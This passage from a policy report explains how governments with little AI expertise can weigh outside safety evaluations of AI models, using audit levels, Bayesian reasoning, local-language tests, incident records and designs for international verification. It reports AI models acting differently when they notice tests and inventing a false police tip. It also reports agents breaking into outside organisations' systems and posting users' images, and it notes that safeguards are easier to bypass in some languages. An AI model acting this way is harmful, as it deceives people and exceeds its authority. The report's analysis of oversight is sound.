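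The institute might end up with a score of 80%, but the guidance doesn't cover whether that score makes the model dangerous, because the Network left the interpretation of results out of its scope. The Network also left out tests of safeguards, tests of agents (models that use tools and carry out long tasks), studies of how a model tends to behave, and assessments that need specialists in a field such as biology. The guidance doesn't cover how to build new tests either. These omissions include most of what AISI and METR were arguing with Anthropic about in 2026.

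The Network plans to turn to agents next, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Some members have published advice on other gaps. France's institute suggests that evaluators with little money should first ask which decision a test will inform and what result would change it, then begin with light tests. Singapore's institute discusses how to test a complete system, such as a chatbot with its filters and data sources, instead of the model alone. This advice is sensible for beginners, but it doesn't give them the skill that harder tests require.

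### What other governments receive

Most governments see only the system cards, risk reports, and summaries that developers and evaluators such as AISI and METR publish. AISI also publishes its testing software, Inspect, so a ministry with programmers can run some of the same tests. Evaluators have good reason to hold back details on the most dangerous subjects. AISI reports that Canada's institute recommends openness about aims and methods, but would withhold test data on biological or cyber weapons and instructions for defeating safeguards.

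These summaries are also hard to compare. According to AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, members of the Network agreed that evaluators should explain their methods, state their uncertainty, and make their main findings understandable to non-specialists. They did not agree on how flexible a template for reports should be or how much evaluators should disclose.

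The signatories of the Paris Declaration of 9 November 2026 agree to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold test protocols, benchmarking tools, risk assessments and results (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). An official in Freetown could then compare different institutes' findings on one model without first learning how each institute writes its reports.

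The Dutch government lists nine signatory governments, up from six in a version Canada published earlier: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also lists nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. The United States and Google are not listed, so CAISI, the US evaluator, and Google, one of the leading developers, have not promised to contribute.

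The declaration's wording gives signatories wide discretion. Developers will support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and consistently with existing arrangements. A company could keep its existing agreements, refuse every new evaluator and still say that it had complied. The declaration doesn't name anyone to decide which findings are sensitive, set a date for the repository or set a penalty for leaving it empty. Signatories recognise that the Network can make results more accessible to countries in different regions, but they give those countries no right to request anything.

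A standard format would still be valuable. If every report had to state what access the evaluator had and who could edit the text, readers could see at once that METR's October and November reviews of Anthropic rested on very different evidence. But the repository can't supply evidence that its contributors have withheld, such as the examples that lowered METR's opinion of Anthropic's monitoring.

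### The capacity gap

*Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, a study by Dias for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, explains why many governments can't simply repeat the published tests. Dias interviewed 20 practitioners in Africa, Latin America and East and Southeast Asia and found shortages of skills, computing power and money.

National budgets for AI safety differ greatly. In 2025 the United States allocated $82 million to its AI safety institute, the UK $65 million, the EU $51 million and Canada $36.5 million. Dias puts initial allocations for trust and safety at about $7 million in Brazil and $2 million in India, though the categories may not match exactly. Brazil and India are large countries with substantial technology industries, so most developing countries will have less to spend.

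Many finance ministries could afford to run some standard tests. Stanford University researchers spent about $38,000 on access to commercial models for a broad comparison of 30 models, and used an estimated 19,500 hours of processor time to test the open ones. Hiring people who can design a test and recognise a misleading result is harder, because the work requires knowledge of machine learning, statistics and the subject being tested. Dias found few relevant courses in developing countries, and many of the people who qualify leave for better pay abroad.

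Existing tests may also miss local problems, and a country can't get ready-made local versions from an institute in London. A widely used test of bias covers race, gender, religion and several other categories, but not caste. Before they could use it in India, evaluators had to check and rewrite the questions, have people verify that they made sense locally, translate them into seven languages and develop new measures.

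Poorer countries have little say in the forums that set AI standards. A UN advisory body found in 2024 that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, belonged to none of seven major AI governance initiatives outside the UN. Kenya is the only developing country in the international network of AI safety institutes, although India, China and Brazil now have institutes of their own.

The law can also be an obstacle. Some of the evidence about how a model behaves comes from records of its conversations with users. Dias notes that an American privacy statute can prevent companies from giving the content of personal communications to foreign authorities unless their country has a suitable agreement with the United States. A government could pass a law demanding access to models, as the EU has, but the EU's rules have drawn threats of tariffs, and a country that depends on foreign aid would find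 such threats much harder to withstand.

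## How a government can judge an evaluation it could not perform

Suppose a health ministry wants to put a chatbot in its clinics, and the supplier sends three favourable evaluations of the underlying model. The ministry can't repeat the tests, but it can ask how each evaluator worked and decide how much each report should change its view. It can also test the chatbot in the languages its patients speak. Four or five people could do most of this, perhaps an auditor, a lawyer, a statistician and a software engineer, with help from nurses. Like the informed customer in nuclear licensing, they would depend on other people's technical work but could question it.

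### Six questions for any evaluation

| Question | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|
| Was the tested model the one on sale? | The report doesn't give the exact version, or the filters and tools differ from those the ministry will get |
| What access did the evaluator have? | The evaluator had only a few days, or saw only what the public can see |
| Who paid, and who could block or edit the report? | The developer had a veto, or the report is silent about it |
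| What did the evaluator leave out? | The report lists no exclusions |
| What result would have counted as failure? | Nobody set a threshold in advance, or the developer has since moved it |
| What has changed since the test? | The developer has released a new version or added new tools |

If a report doesn't answer a question, the ministry can write to the evaluator. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without a good reason, and a ministry can treat an unexplained refusal to answer the same way.

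Evaluators often test a version of a model that ordinary customers can't use. Claude models usually run in cybersecurity tests without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic adds before release, which Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes as standard practice. Such tests show what the model could do if the safeguards failed, but not how well the safeguards work. A buyer should worry more about getting a model with weaker safeguards than the one the evaluator tested. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers run many versions of a model at once, including some with different guardrails made for a single customer, such as a government agency. Even if the model stays the same, a relaxed filter or a new tool can change the risk. The ministry should get the version and settings of its chatbot in writing and compare them with those in the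 evaluation report.

Brundage and colleagues found that developers usually grant access through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. These contracts can give the developer substantial influence over what an evaluator examines and publishes, and when. An evaluator that takes a developer's money isn't necessarily biased, since companies also pay their own financial auditors. But one that earns most of its income from a single developer risks losing that income if it displeases the developer, so the ministry should also ask about the evaluator's other clients.

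A good sign in an evaluation report is a list of what the tests left out. In its guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the Network tells evaluators to state what a test covers and what it doesn't. Anthropic did this when it released Claude Haiku 4.5 in October 2025. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes the passage. Anthropic had put the model in staged situations where it could commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame someone for financial crimes. The model's output often included remarks that it was being tested, so Anthropic didn't trust the results as a guide to real behaviour and withheld the full set. An official with no technical training can tell from this that the tests didn't settle how the model would really behave in such situations.

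A developer can change its thresholds between reports. Anthropic's trigger for novel weapons used to apply to AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make them, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. It now applies to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic reports that its models may give such people significant uplift but don't meet the new threshold. The change may be justified, since the old wording was vague. But an official who compared the two versions would see that the models might have met the old threshold, and could ask Anthropic to explain the change.

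Evaluations also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct finding can become misleading within days or weeks, and want every report to state the conditions under which its findings hold. The ministry could apply this rule itself by setting aside any evaluation of a model version it no longer uses until someone shows that the findings also apply to the current version.

An evaluator can answer all six questions well and still have run a poor test. A government can use the questions to identify reports that nobody should rely on, but they are much less useful for telling a competent evaluator from an excellent one.

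### Four levels of assurance

An assurance level is a grade for how much confidence an audit supports. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels and give very rough cost estimates.

| Level | Time | Main access | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, through the interface that programmers use, plus a little internal information | $300,000–600,000 |
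| 2. Moderate | Months | Some of the model's inner workings, safety documents, samples of logs, staff in several departments | $1 million or more |
| 3. High | Several years | All models, training data, decisions and relevant staff | Several million dollars a year |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | Everything at level 3, plus tamper-evident records, computing hardware and unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year |

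Suppose a developer announces that it tested whether a new model could help with biological weapons and that the model met the company's own rule for release.

At level 1, an evaluator runs its own tests on the model for a few weeks, reads some documents and interviews key staff. It can find dangerous abilities that show up under standard methods, and obvious gaps between the company's policy and its paperwork. But it largely takes the company's word for everything else. It could miss an ability that only a very skilled tester would bring out, or a riskier model that the company uses internally. At most, it can conclude that it found no serious problem in this system in the time it had.

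A level 2 auditor repeats a sample of the company's tests to see whether the company ran them as described. It reads the records of the release decision and asks staff in different departments what happened. It also checks that the model it examined is the one customers are using. This should expose carelessness and selective reporting in the areas the auditor samples, but not in the rest of the company. The auditor still assumes that the company isn't trying to deceive it.

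Level 3 auditors stay for years and may look at anything. They watch major training and release decisions as the company makes them, and look for undisclosed large training runs by checking its use of computing power. They should catch most concealment, but a company that tampered with the monitoring equipment might still fool them. Someone other than the company has to pay them.

Level 4 is for readers who think the company would cheat if it could. Several teams with no shared dependencies verify the hardware and records, inspect sites at short notice and attack their own monitoring system to find its weaknesses. Brundage and colleagues compare the resulting confidence with what states require of an arms control treaty.

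In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues placed the best existing practice at level 1. Most outside assessments fell below it because they relied on public information and public products. The group thought level 2 could be ready by mid-2026. If serious investment began soon, level 3 might follow in early 2027 and level 4 late that year. These dates may be optimistic, because several contributors work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI and would gain from more auditing.

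In its autumn work inside Anthropic, METR had access close to level 2, but it studied the pace of AI research, not whether the company's safety practices as a whole matched its claims. Its access during ten days with Claude Mythos 5.1 before the model's release was closer to level 1. So at the end of 2026, a government relying on published evaluations has to assume that the developer was honest with the evaluator.

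Some governments that can't build an institute could afford these audits. India's initial $2 million for trust and safety would pay for three to six audits at level 1, but the developer would have to agree to each one.

### How much a favourable report is worth

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much a report should change the ministry's mind. Suppose that before reading anything the ministry thinks there is a 20% chance that a safety claim is false. An evaluator passes 95% of true claims and 40% of false ones. Out of 1,000 such claims, 800 are true and the evaluator passes 760 of them. It also passes 80 of the 200 false ones. So 80 of its 840 passes are mistakes:

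P(false | pass) = (0.40 × 0.20) ÷ (0.40 × 0.20 + 0.95 × 0.80) = 0.08 ÷ 0.84 ≈ 9.5%

A second evaluator with the same error rates then tests the 840 claims that passed. If its mistakes are fully independent of the first evaluator's, it passes 722 of the 760 true claims and 32 of the 80 false ones. The chance that a claim with two passes is false is 32 ÷ 754, or about 4.2%. If the second evaluator repeats the first one's errors, it passes the same 840 claims and the chance stays at 9.5%.

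| What the ministry has | Chance that the claim is false |
|---|---|
| No report | 20% |
| One pass | 9.5% |
| Two passes, fully independent | 4.2% |
| Two passes, the second evaluator repeating the first one's errors | 9.5% |
| Two passes, the second evaluator missing 70% of the false claims that the first one missed | 7.2% |
| One pass from an evaluator that passes 90% of false claims | 19% |
| One pass and one fail, fully independent | 56% |

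Two independent investigations are better evidence than five reports that repeat the same mistakes. Evaluators can make the same mistakes without copying each other if they all start from the developer's account of how the model works, use the same public test questions, or have the same AI model grade the answers. A government should ask where each evaluator got its evidence before giving weight to the number of reports that agree.

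A lenient evaluator is almost useless even if it is independent. If an evaluator passes 90% of false claims, its approval lowers the chance that a claim is false only from 20% to 19%. It would take about 16 independent approvals of this kind to match one from the better evaluator.

A fail should count for more than a pass in this example. The better evaluator fails 60% of false claims but only 5% of true ones, so a fail is strong evidence that a claim is false. If one such evaluator passes a claim and another fails it, the claim is more likely false than true, so the ministry shouldn't treat the two reports as cancelling out.

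The right to block publication also matters because it lets a developer hide failed evaluations. Suppose a developer can hire up to three independent evaluators, one after another, and publishes only the first pass. A false claim then has a 78% chance of getting a pass (1 − 0.6³), and a true one is almost certain to get one. The ministry sees one favourable report and may believe there is a 9.5% chance that the claim is false, when the chance is about 16%. Even an honest evaluator can't be relied on to correct this, because it may not know about the others.

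The weak point of the calculation is the error rates, which I chose for illustration only.

Nobody knows how often evaluators pass false safety claims. Measuring this requires finding out later which claims were false, and a false claim that passed may stay hidden for years. There have also been few evaluations, and an evaluator's record with last year's models may not apply to this year's. METR doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk, which suggests that the rate of false passes could be high, but METR did not estimate the rate.

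Researchers could give evaluators models with planted faults and count how many they find. This would help compare evaluators, although planted faults may be easier to find than unknown ones. Without such figures, the ministry can try several assumptions about how often the evaluator passes false claims. If it would still buy the chatbot assuming a rate of 90%, it isn't really relying on the report. If the purchase makes sense only at 40%, the ministry needs better evidence about the evaluator. It should also vary its initial estimate of the chance that the claim is false. An official who starts at 50% should still put that chance at 30% after one pass from the better evaluator.

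### What a state can test itself

The ministry knows its own patients better than any foreign institute does. In November 2026, the UN's scientific panel on AI reported that models perform substantially worse in many underrepresented languages, according to the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*. People can also bypass a model's safety protections more easily in some languages with little training data. A good result in English may therefore not hold in these languages, and the panel points to test sets developed with native speakers as a way to check.

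A mistranslation can hide an emergency. Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave an example at the launch of a research network in February, covered in Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026). Some local languages describe a pregnant woman's waters breaking with a phrase that translates as "thrown away water". A chatbot that takes this literally could miss the start of labour, but a local midwife wouldn't.

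The ministry can follow the French institute's advice and start from a decision, such as whether the chatbot may answer pregnancy questions in the language most patients speak. The ministry would agree beforehand not to allow this if the chatbot misses more than a set number of danger signs. It could then begin with a light test, in which nurses write 50 messages describing such signs in the words patients use. If the chatbot misses several, the ministry has its answer after a few days' work. If it misses none, a larger test is worth the money. The French institute also wants evaluators to state the limits of their results, as AISI reports. Here, the results would cover only one language and one subject.

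J-PAL's *An AI evaluation framework for the development sector* describes how to score such a helpline. Evaluators write ideal answers to typical messages and compare the chatbot's answers with them. In one example, a woman reports a headache and vomiting since the previous morning and can't see properly. An answer that recognises the possible danger and connects her to a nurse scores 5 out of 5 for relevance, 4 for empathy and 5 for completeness, or 93% overall.

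An average like this can hide a dangerous answer. A relevant, kind reply that didn't mention the nurse might score 5, 5 and 2, which is still 80%. The ministry should therefore count missed danger signs separately.

The test should also use enough messages. If the chatbot misses no danger signs in 50 messages, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 6%, by the 3/*n* rule. After 300 messages with no misses, the upper limit falls to about 1%. A helpline that receives 10,000 such messages a year could still miss up to about 100. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many the clinics miss now, so nurses should answer a sample of the same messages for comparison. The Network's guidance recommends human baselines like this one and suggests keeping test questions private, since a developer could otherwise train a model on them.

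The test should run on the chatbot that patients will use, with its filters and data sources in place. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models* recommends accessing the system the way its users do. A ministry can't do this if the supplier will only demonstrate the product on its own computers, so the contract should include the right to test. The ministry has the most leverage to get this before it signs. Urvashi Aneja, founder of Digital Futures Lab, one of the groups behind the new network, considers procurement an important source of leverage for poorer countries.

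Native speakers can also test the safeguards by translating requests that the chatbot refuses in English, such as help with a common fraud, and seeing whether it refuses them in the local language. If it complies, they have shown that the safeguard fails in that language, which the developer may not have known. They learn much less from a refusal, because they aren't expert attackers.

Most of the cost of these tests is people's time. Testing agents costs more. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that one comparison of nine models cost about $40,000 and that a single test run on a frontier model can cost $2,829. Sharing test sets would save money, and the network that Aneja helped to launch plans to build some in several languages. But Africa alone has more than 2,000 languages, and the Masakhane African Language Hub works on only 50 of them, so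 many ministries will have to write their own questions.

Openly available models can be easier to keep under review than models accessed through a supplier. The UN panel notes that countries can run or adapt them instead of buying access to a frontier model, according to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026). A ministry that runs its own copy knows which version it tested, and the model changes only when the ministry changes it. But the ministry also becomes responsible for filters and monitoring that a commercial supplier might have provided.

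### What incident records add

Incidents can reveal behaviour that nobody thought to test. In September the UN panel examined the summer's break-in, in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI entered Hugging Face's systems. Panel member Qinghua Lu said that aviation, medicine and cybersecurity had learned to manage high-risk systems partly through incident reporting and independent scrutiny (United Nations, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, 2026). Lu added that these practices may not be enough as agents become more capable and harder to monitor.

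A smaller incident in Philadelphia is more useful to a government without experts. At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip through the city police's website for unsolved murders. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone matching the description near the street named on the page. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms.

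The police department's system flagged the tip as spam, so the tip never reached the homicide investigators. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the model had sent it. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. Anthropic didn't know about the tip for 72 of the 81 days, so a law requiring prompt disclosure would have shortened the delay by at most nine days.

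Two days after telling the police, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes several kinds of unintended action and rates their real-world impact as minimal. That rating is fair for Philadelphia, but partly because of a spam filter that the police had not set up to stop AI models. Anthropic did not name the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. A ministry that wanted to know whether a model had touched its website would have had to wait for Anthropic to get in touch.

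The case also shows the limits of testing before release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Haiku 4.5 covers the model's safety when it works autonomously. The scenarios whose results Anthropic withheld involved blackmail, murder and false accusations. A police chief could have read all of this and still not realized that the model might fill in a tip form.

Once the police knew where to look, they could confirm what had happened without any AI expertise. They had the form, its text and the time it arrived, none of which Anthropic controlled. Few other kinds of evidence about a frontier model are as easy for an ordinary public body to check.

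A developer's list of incidents depends on how thoroughly the developer searched. In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cyber tests and disclosed three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. In August, while preparing material for METR, an outside evaluator, Anthropic found a set of records that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case, from January. METR's request thus helped correct the count before METR had read anything. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as severe. AISI, a government tester, reported an incident in its own tests of Mythos 5 on 4 August, and Anthropic published its assessment of the model's behaviour in those tests on 23 October.

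A developer that reports no incidents may have safe models, or it may not have searched. Judging developers by their incident counts would therefore penalize those that search hardest. It's better to ask each developer how many records it searched, by what method, and whether anyone outside the company checked its work.

Officials can also consult public collections such as the AI Incident Database, which groups reports by incident and lets anyone download the whole set. One entry from September 2026 concerns OpenAI agents that reportedly posted ChatGPT users' images to outside websites in 53 instances. These collections include only incidents that somebody noticed and wrote about, so they are a poor guide to how often things go wrong. They are more useful for checking claims that a model never does something, because one confirmed case disproves such a claim.

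The ministry should also keep its own record. Clinics could save every harmful or strange answer with the date, the exact text and the chatbot's version. The contract could require the supplier to report, within a few days, relevant incidents that happen elsewhere. After a year, the ministry would have evidence from its own use of the chatbot that doesn't depend on the developer's searches for problems.

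### Claims that stay out of reach

None of this would let the ministry confirm that a model can't help someone make a biological weapon. The ministry can ask whether the evaluator was independent and had enough time, but it can't tell whether a better tester would have gotten that help from the model. It shouldn't attempt the test itself, and a clean incident record offers little reassurance when one incident could be a catastrophe.

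The ministry also can't establish how a model behaves when it doesn't treat its situation as a possible test. The ministry's own records provide some evidence about the chatbot in its clinics, where the messages come from real patients, but little about how the same model behaves when it works for days as an agent in another company's network.

A government without AI expertise also cannot detect deliberate deception by a developer. Detecting a hidden model or a falsified log would take an audit at level 3 or 4, which nobody can yet provide. A hidden model might matter even to a country that buys nothing from the developer, since the models that broke into outside organisations in 2026 did so during tests, not while serving customers.

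The ministry can protect its patients by refusing a chatbot that gives unsafe answers in the local language. Refusing to buy a model that could help with a biological weapon or a large cyberattack gives no such protection, because an attacker can use the model from another country. To check claims about these dangers, a government needs someone with access to the developer, whether or not the government buys the model.

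## Designs for shared verification among unequal states

Four kinds of arrangement could give a government without AI expertise someone to check developers' safety claims. States could audit one another's AI regulators, as ICAO audits aviation authorities, or accept the findings of the few governments that test frontier models. Neighbouring states could pool their testers and computers, or all countries could set up one international evaluator. None of these exists yet in a form that would satisfy a cautious health ministry, but a summit in Barbados in November 2026 showed what smaller states want from one.

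### The Bridgetown summit

The United Nations and Barbados held a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown on 23 November. It aimed to narrow the gap between the risks of AI and many countries' capacity to deal with them, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). At that year's high-level week of the UN General Assembly, 135 leaders had raised concerns about AI, compared with three in 2017. More than 250 people from governments, companies, safety institutes, universities and civil society attended the summit, according to the Chinese-language news report *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (谭, 2026).

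Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that the summit issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, which urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. The call is not binding, so its value depends on who provides the money. Participants also proposed regional pools of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used to train and run AI models, to give every country a basic level of computing power.

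António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, asked member states to begin talks on a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework. He wants it to include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, standards, basic transparency, independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, and help for countries that can't implement these alone (allAfrica, 2026). Xinhua reports that he wants states to finish it within a year and also wants more openness about serious incidents and near misses.

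That timetable looks optimistic. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, and the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July, was not meant to produce a treaty, according to GDN Online. A second meeting will follow in New York in 2027. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) describes Britain's presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, as another opportunity, but only if the United States and China take part.

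Small states asked for two things at these meetings, a say in the rules and the skill to apply them. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said that small states often get no chance to give their view on rules that affect them. Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the July dialogue had never taken part in any discussion on AI before. Mottley also argued that a country unable to understand and regulate AI can't protect its own people, as 谭 reports. Sebastian Bastian, a minister in the Bahamas, wants small islands included in global initiatives from the start, and warned that access to the technology means little without the capacity to use and sustain it (The Tribune's *Bastian* (2026)). An arrangement can easily meet one demand and not the other, for example by giving a vote on a technical standard to a government that has nobody who can understand the draft.

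Some richer governments raised the same theme. Finland's transport and communications ministry said the summit's main message included sharing AI's benefits more evenly, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*.

Poorer countries also have reason to complain that the safety agenda overlooks local harms. The leading evaluators concentrate on cyberattacks, biological weapons and models that escape control, but a Caribbean health ministry may have a more immediate problem with a chatbot that misreads creole. The UN's scientific panel found that models do worse in some languages, including Caribbean creoles. Guterres wants every country to be able to test whether AI works safely in local conditions. The complaint is fair as a criticism of how evaluators spend their money, but small states also need the tests that evaluators already run. At the summit, for example, someone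 asked Mottley what should happen if a developer's AI agent hacked a bank in Barbados.

"Independent evaluation" in Guterres's framework leaves open who would do it. The four designs give different answers.

| Design | Who tests the models | Who pays | Who sees the evidence | What a weak state gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certify governments | Developers' home regulators, or testers they approve | Mainly richer members | Home regulators; international auditors see how the regulators work | A verdict on each home regulator |
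| Recognise expert evaluators | A few national institutes | Those countries' taxpayers | The institutes, within limits set by developers | Expert findings at almost no cost |
| Pool by region | Shared regional staff | Members and donors | Regional staff, for products on sale in the region | Tests in local languages and a joint voice |
| Create a central evaluator | International staff | All members, in agreed shares | International staff | Findings, and some say in how the evaluator works |

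### Certifying governments

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify governments' oversight of AI and leave governments to oversee companies and models. The design borrowed from the UN's aviation agency (ICAO), its shipping agency and the Financial Action Task Force, which assesses how well countries fight money laundering. Most of the twelve contributors came from universities and research institutes, but two worked for Microsoft, which such a system would regulate.

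The scheme would work roughly as follows:

1. Member states agree on minimum standards for overseeing frontier AI.
2. Each state writes the standards into its own law. In one version, it licenses large training projects, the companies that run them and big data centres.
3. The organization checks both the law and the state's ability to enforce it, then certifies the state.
4. Certified states ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states.
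5. They may also stop exporting specialised chips and other AI inputs to uncertified states.

The trade penalties are meant to keep members from leaving enforcement to one another. Punishing a country that breaks an agreement takes political effort, so each member would rather the others did it. Trager and colleagues suggest making the bans a condition of certification, so that the penalty would take effect by default and a government would need to make an effort to avoid imposing it. They cite a study which found that treaties with a trade component were much more likely to achieve their aims. They also acknowledge that if one large market left, others could follow until little of the agreement remained.

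Trager, Kreps and Harack, in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, think that even a few major players with a partial consensus would be enough to start the scheme, because their trade rules would then draw in the rest. This is realistic about power, but most states would join after others had written the standards.

The import ban is very broad as it stands. If a shirt factory uses a chatbot from an uncertified country to design its patterns, customs officers can't detect that by examining a shirt. By 2026, a ban covering every such use would affect a large part of world trade. Governments would have to limit the ban to AI products themselves, and even these are hard to stop at a border, as Trager and colleagues recognise.

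Rwanda would learn from a certificate whether the American government oversees Anthropic properly, but it would not see Anthropic's test results. Under the proposal, a state that can't afford a regulator could ask the organization to monitor companies on its behalf, and the state would impose any penalties. This service covers only companies under the requesting state's own jurisdiction, so it could help a country oversee a domestic start-up, but Rwanda couldn't use it to have Anthropic inspected in San Francisco.

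Experience in aviation supports part of this design. ICAO has audited nearly every government, including powerful ones, against the same questions, and other states use the results. But a favourable judgement of a government can miss serious problems. Pakistan scored above 75% while some of its pilots held fraudulent licences, and the FAA had a strong reputation when it approved the 737 MAX. The Financial Action Task Force assesses 11 outcomes to try to determine whether a country's rules work in practice as well as on paper. There is no agreed list of this kind for AI.

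Aviation's penalties are harder to apply to AI. The United States and the EU restrict airlines from countries with weak oversight, and this works because those airlines want American and European passengers. With AI, the country that fails the audit might be the United States, which still has no federal law on frontier models. If Ghana banned American AI in response, it would hurt itself far more than the developers.

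Later writers disagree about the penalties. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, would allow only countries with a certified system of regulation to import the most advanced chips. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) criticises export controls and "technological blockades", which it says have failed to stop AI from spreading and have made countries less willing to cooperate on safety. Most of its contributors are Chinese, and China is the main target of American chip controls, so they have a clear interest in opposing them. Even so, some governments will see a safety certificate that decides who may buy chips as a trade weapon. One of the report's two leaders, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, had also contributed to the 2023 proposal.

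### ICAO's eight elements, rewritten for AI

Auditors need standards to audit against, and ICAO compares each state's system with standards that its members have already accepted. The table below is a draft of how ICAO's eight critical elements might read for AI, with separate duties for the few governments that host a frontier developer and the many that only use foreign models. In the last column, "can borrow" means that rules from aviation or nuclear safety would work with small changes.

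| Element | Government that hosts a developer | Government that uses foreign models | Agreed standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Legislation | Power to demand models and records, and to stop a release | Power to test products on sale and suspend their use | Can borrow |
| 2. Regulations | Rules on required tests and incident reports | Rules on which uses need evidence, such as medical advice | Missing |
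| 3. Authority, staff and money | An independent regulator that can pay specialists enough to keep them | A funded office outside the ministry that promotes AI | Can borrow |
| 4. Qualified personnel | Minimum qualifications and retraining for evaluators | Training for auditors, statisticians and language testers | Missing |
| 5. Guidance and tools | Secure test systems and methods for dangerous capabilities | Local test questions and a guide to reading evaluations | Partial |
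| 6. Licensing | A decision on whether a company may release a model | A decision on whether a public body may use a product | Missing |
| 7. Surveillance | Inspections, and new tests when a model changes | Repeat tests and a record of harmful answers | Missing |
| 8. Resolution of safety issues | Deadlines for repairs, fines and power to withdraw a model | Contract deadlines and power to cut off a product | Partial |

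Element 5 is partial because the Network has agreed on guidance for automated tests but not for tests of agents or safeguards. Element 8 is partial because any industry can track a fault until someone fixes it, but governments have not agreed which AI incidents are serious or what would prove that a developer had resolved one.

The gaps are where an audit matters most. An auditor could establish that a regulator had examined a model before release, but not whether the regulator should have refused it, because no agreed test result separates an acceptable model from an unacceptable one. An audit done now would mostly check laws and offices, and Nigeria's 2023 result showed that these can be in good order while inspections are not.

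Under ICAO's rule on questions that don't apply, Barbados would not lose marks for failing to license training projects, because nobody runs any there, but it would still have to show that it can judge what it buys.

### Recognising the expert evaluators

A small state could write into its purchasing rules that it accepts findings from bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute or the EU's AI Office. Australia did something similar when it adopted the US Federal Aviation Administration's conditions for returning the Boeing 737 MAX to service. British or European taxpayers would pay for the tests, and the small state would need only a few people who could understand the results.

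A state without AI expertise could accept the general findings of another state's review and test for itself what differs locally, as the UAE's nuclear regulator did with South Korea's reactor review. For a clinic's chatbot, it would test the languages, filters and sources of medical advice.

The value of such recognition depends on the institution behind it. Rost rates the accountability of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as strong. Manufacturers must show evidence of safety before they sell a device, and the FDA publishes summaries of its decisions, keeps a database of harmful events and can recall devices. A foreign ministry can therefore read the reasons for a decision and watch for later problems. By early 2025, the FDA had authorised more than 1,250 medical devices with AI, but none that used generative AI, the kind behind chatbots. The British institute tests generative models,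 but it cannot demand access to them or recall them.

Recognition also leaves the weak state with no say. Rost uses the term "non-domination" for the principle in political theory that power is legitimate only if the people affected by a decision can challenge it. A ministry that adopts a British finding can't appeal against it or make the institute test in Kinyarwanda. If many governments recognised the same three institutes, those institutes would become gatekeepers, since a developer they hadn't tested would struggle to sell.

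An agreement to recognise AI evaluations could reduce this imbalance by giving its members two rights that already exist in the older industries. Members could submit written questions and expect an answer, as under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, and they could receive safety instructions, as countries do from an aircraft's state of design. Neither right would require a developer to reveal much more than it already shows the evaluator.

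The choice of evaluators would also be political. The Network has no Chinese member, so an agreement built on it would be what Trager and colleagues call a club of aligned countries. Clubs are quicker to set up and their members share secrets more readily, but outsiders are less inclined to accept their standards. A government that uses both American and Chinese models could still easily have the Chinese ones tested if their weights are downloadable.

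Aviation regulators have relied on recognising each other's certifications for decades, and most of the time it has worked. But the 737 MAX showed that it can fail. Where a mistake could kill people, at least, a government that recognises AI evaluations should ask for two that rest on separate evidence, though two such evaluations are seldom available at present.

### Pooling evaluators and computers by region

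Neighbouring countries often share languages that distant institutes neglect. One set of medical test questions in Kiswahili could serve the health ministries of Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda, and Caribbean states could share tests for related creoles. A regional team would also see products as local clinics get them, with the same filters and settings.

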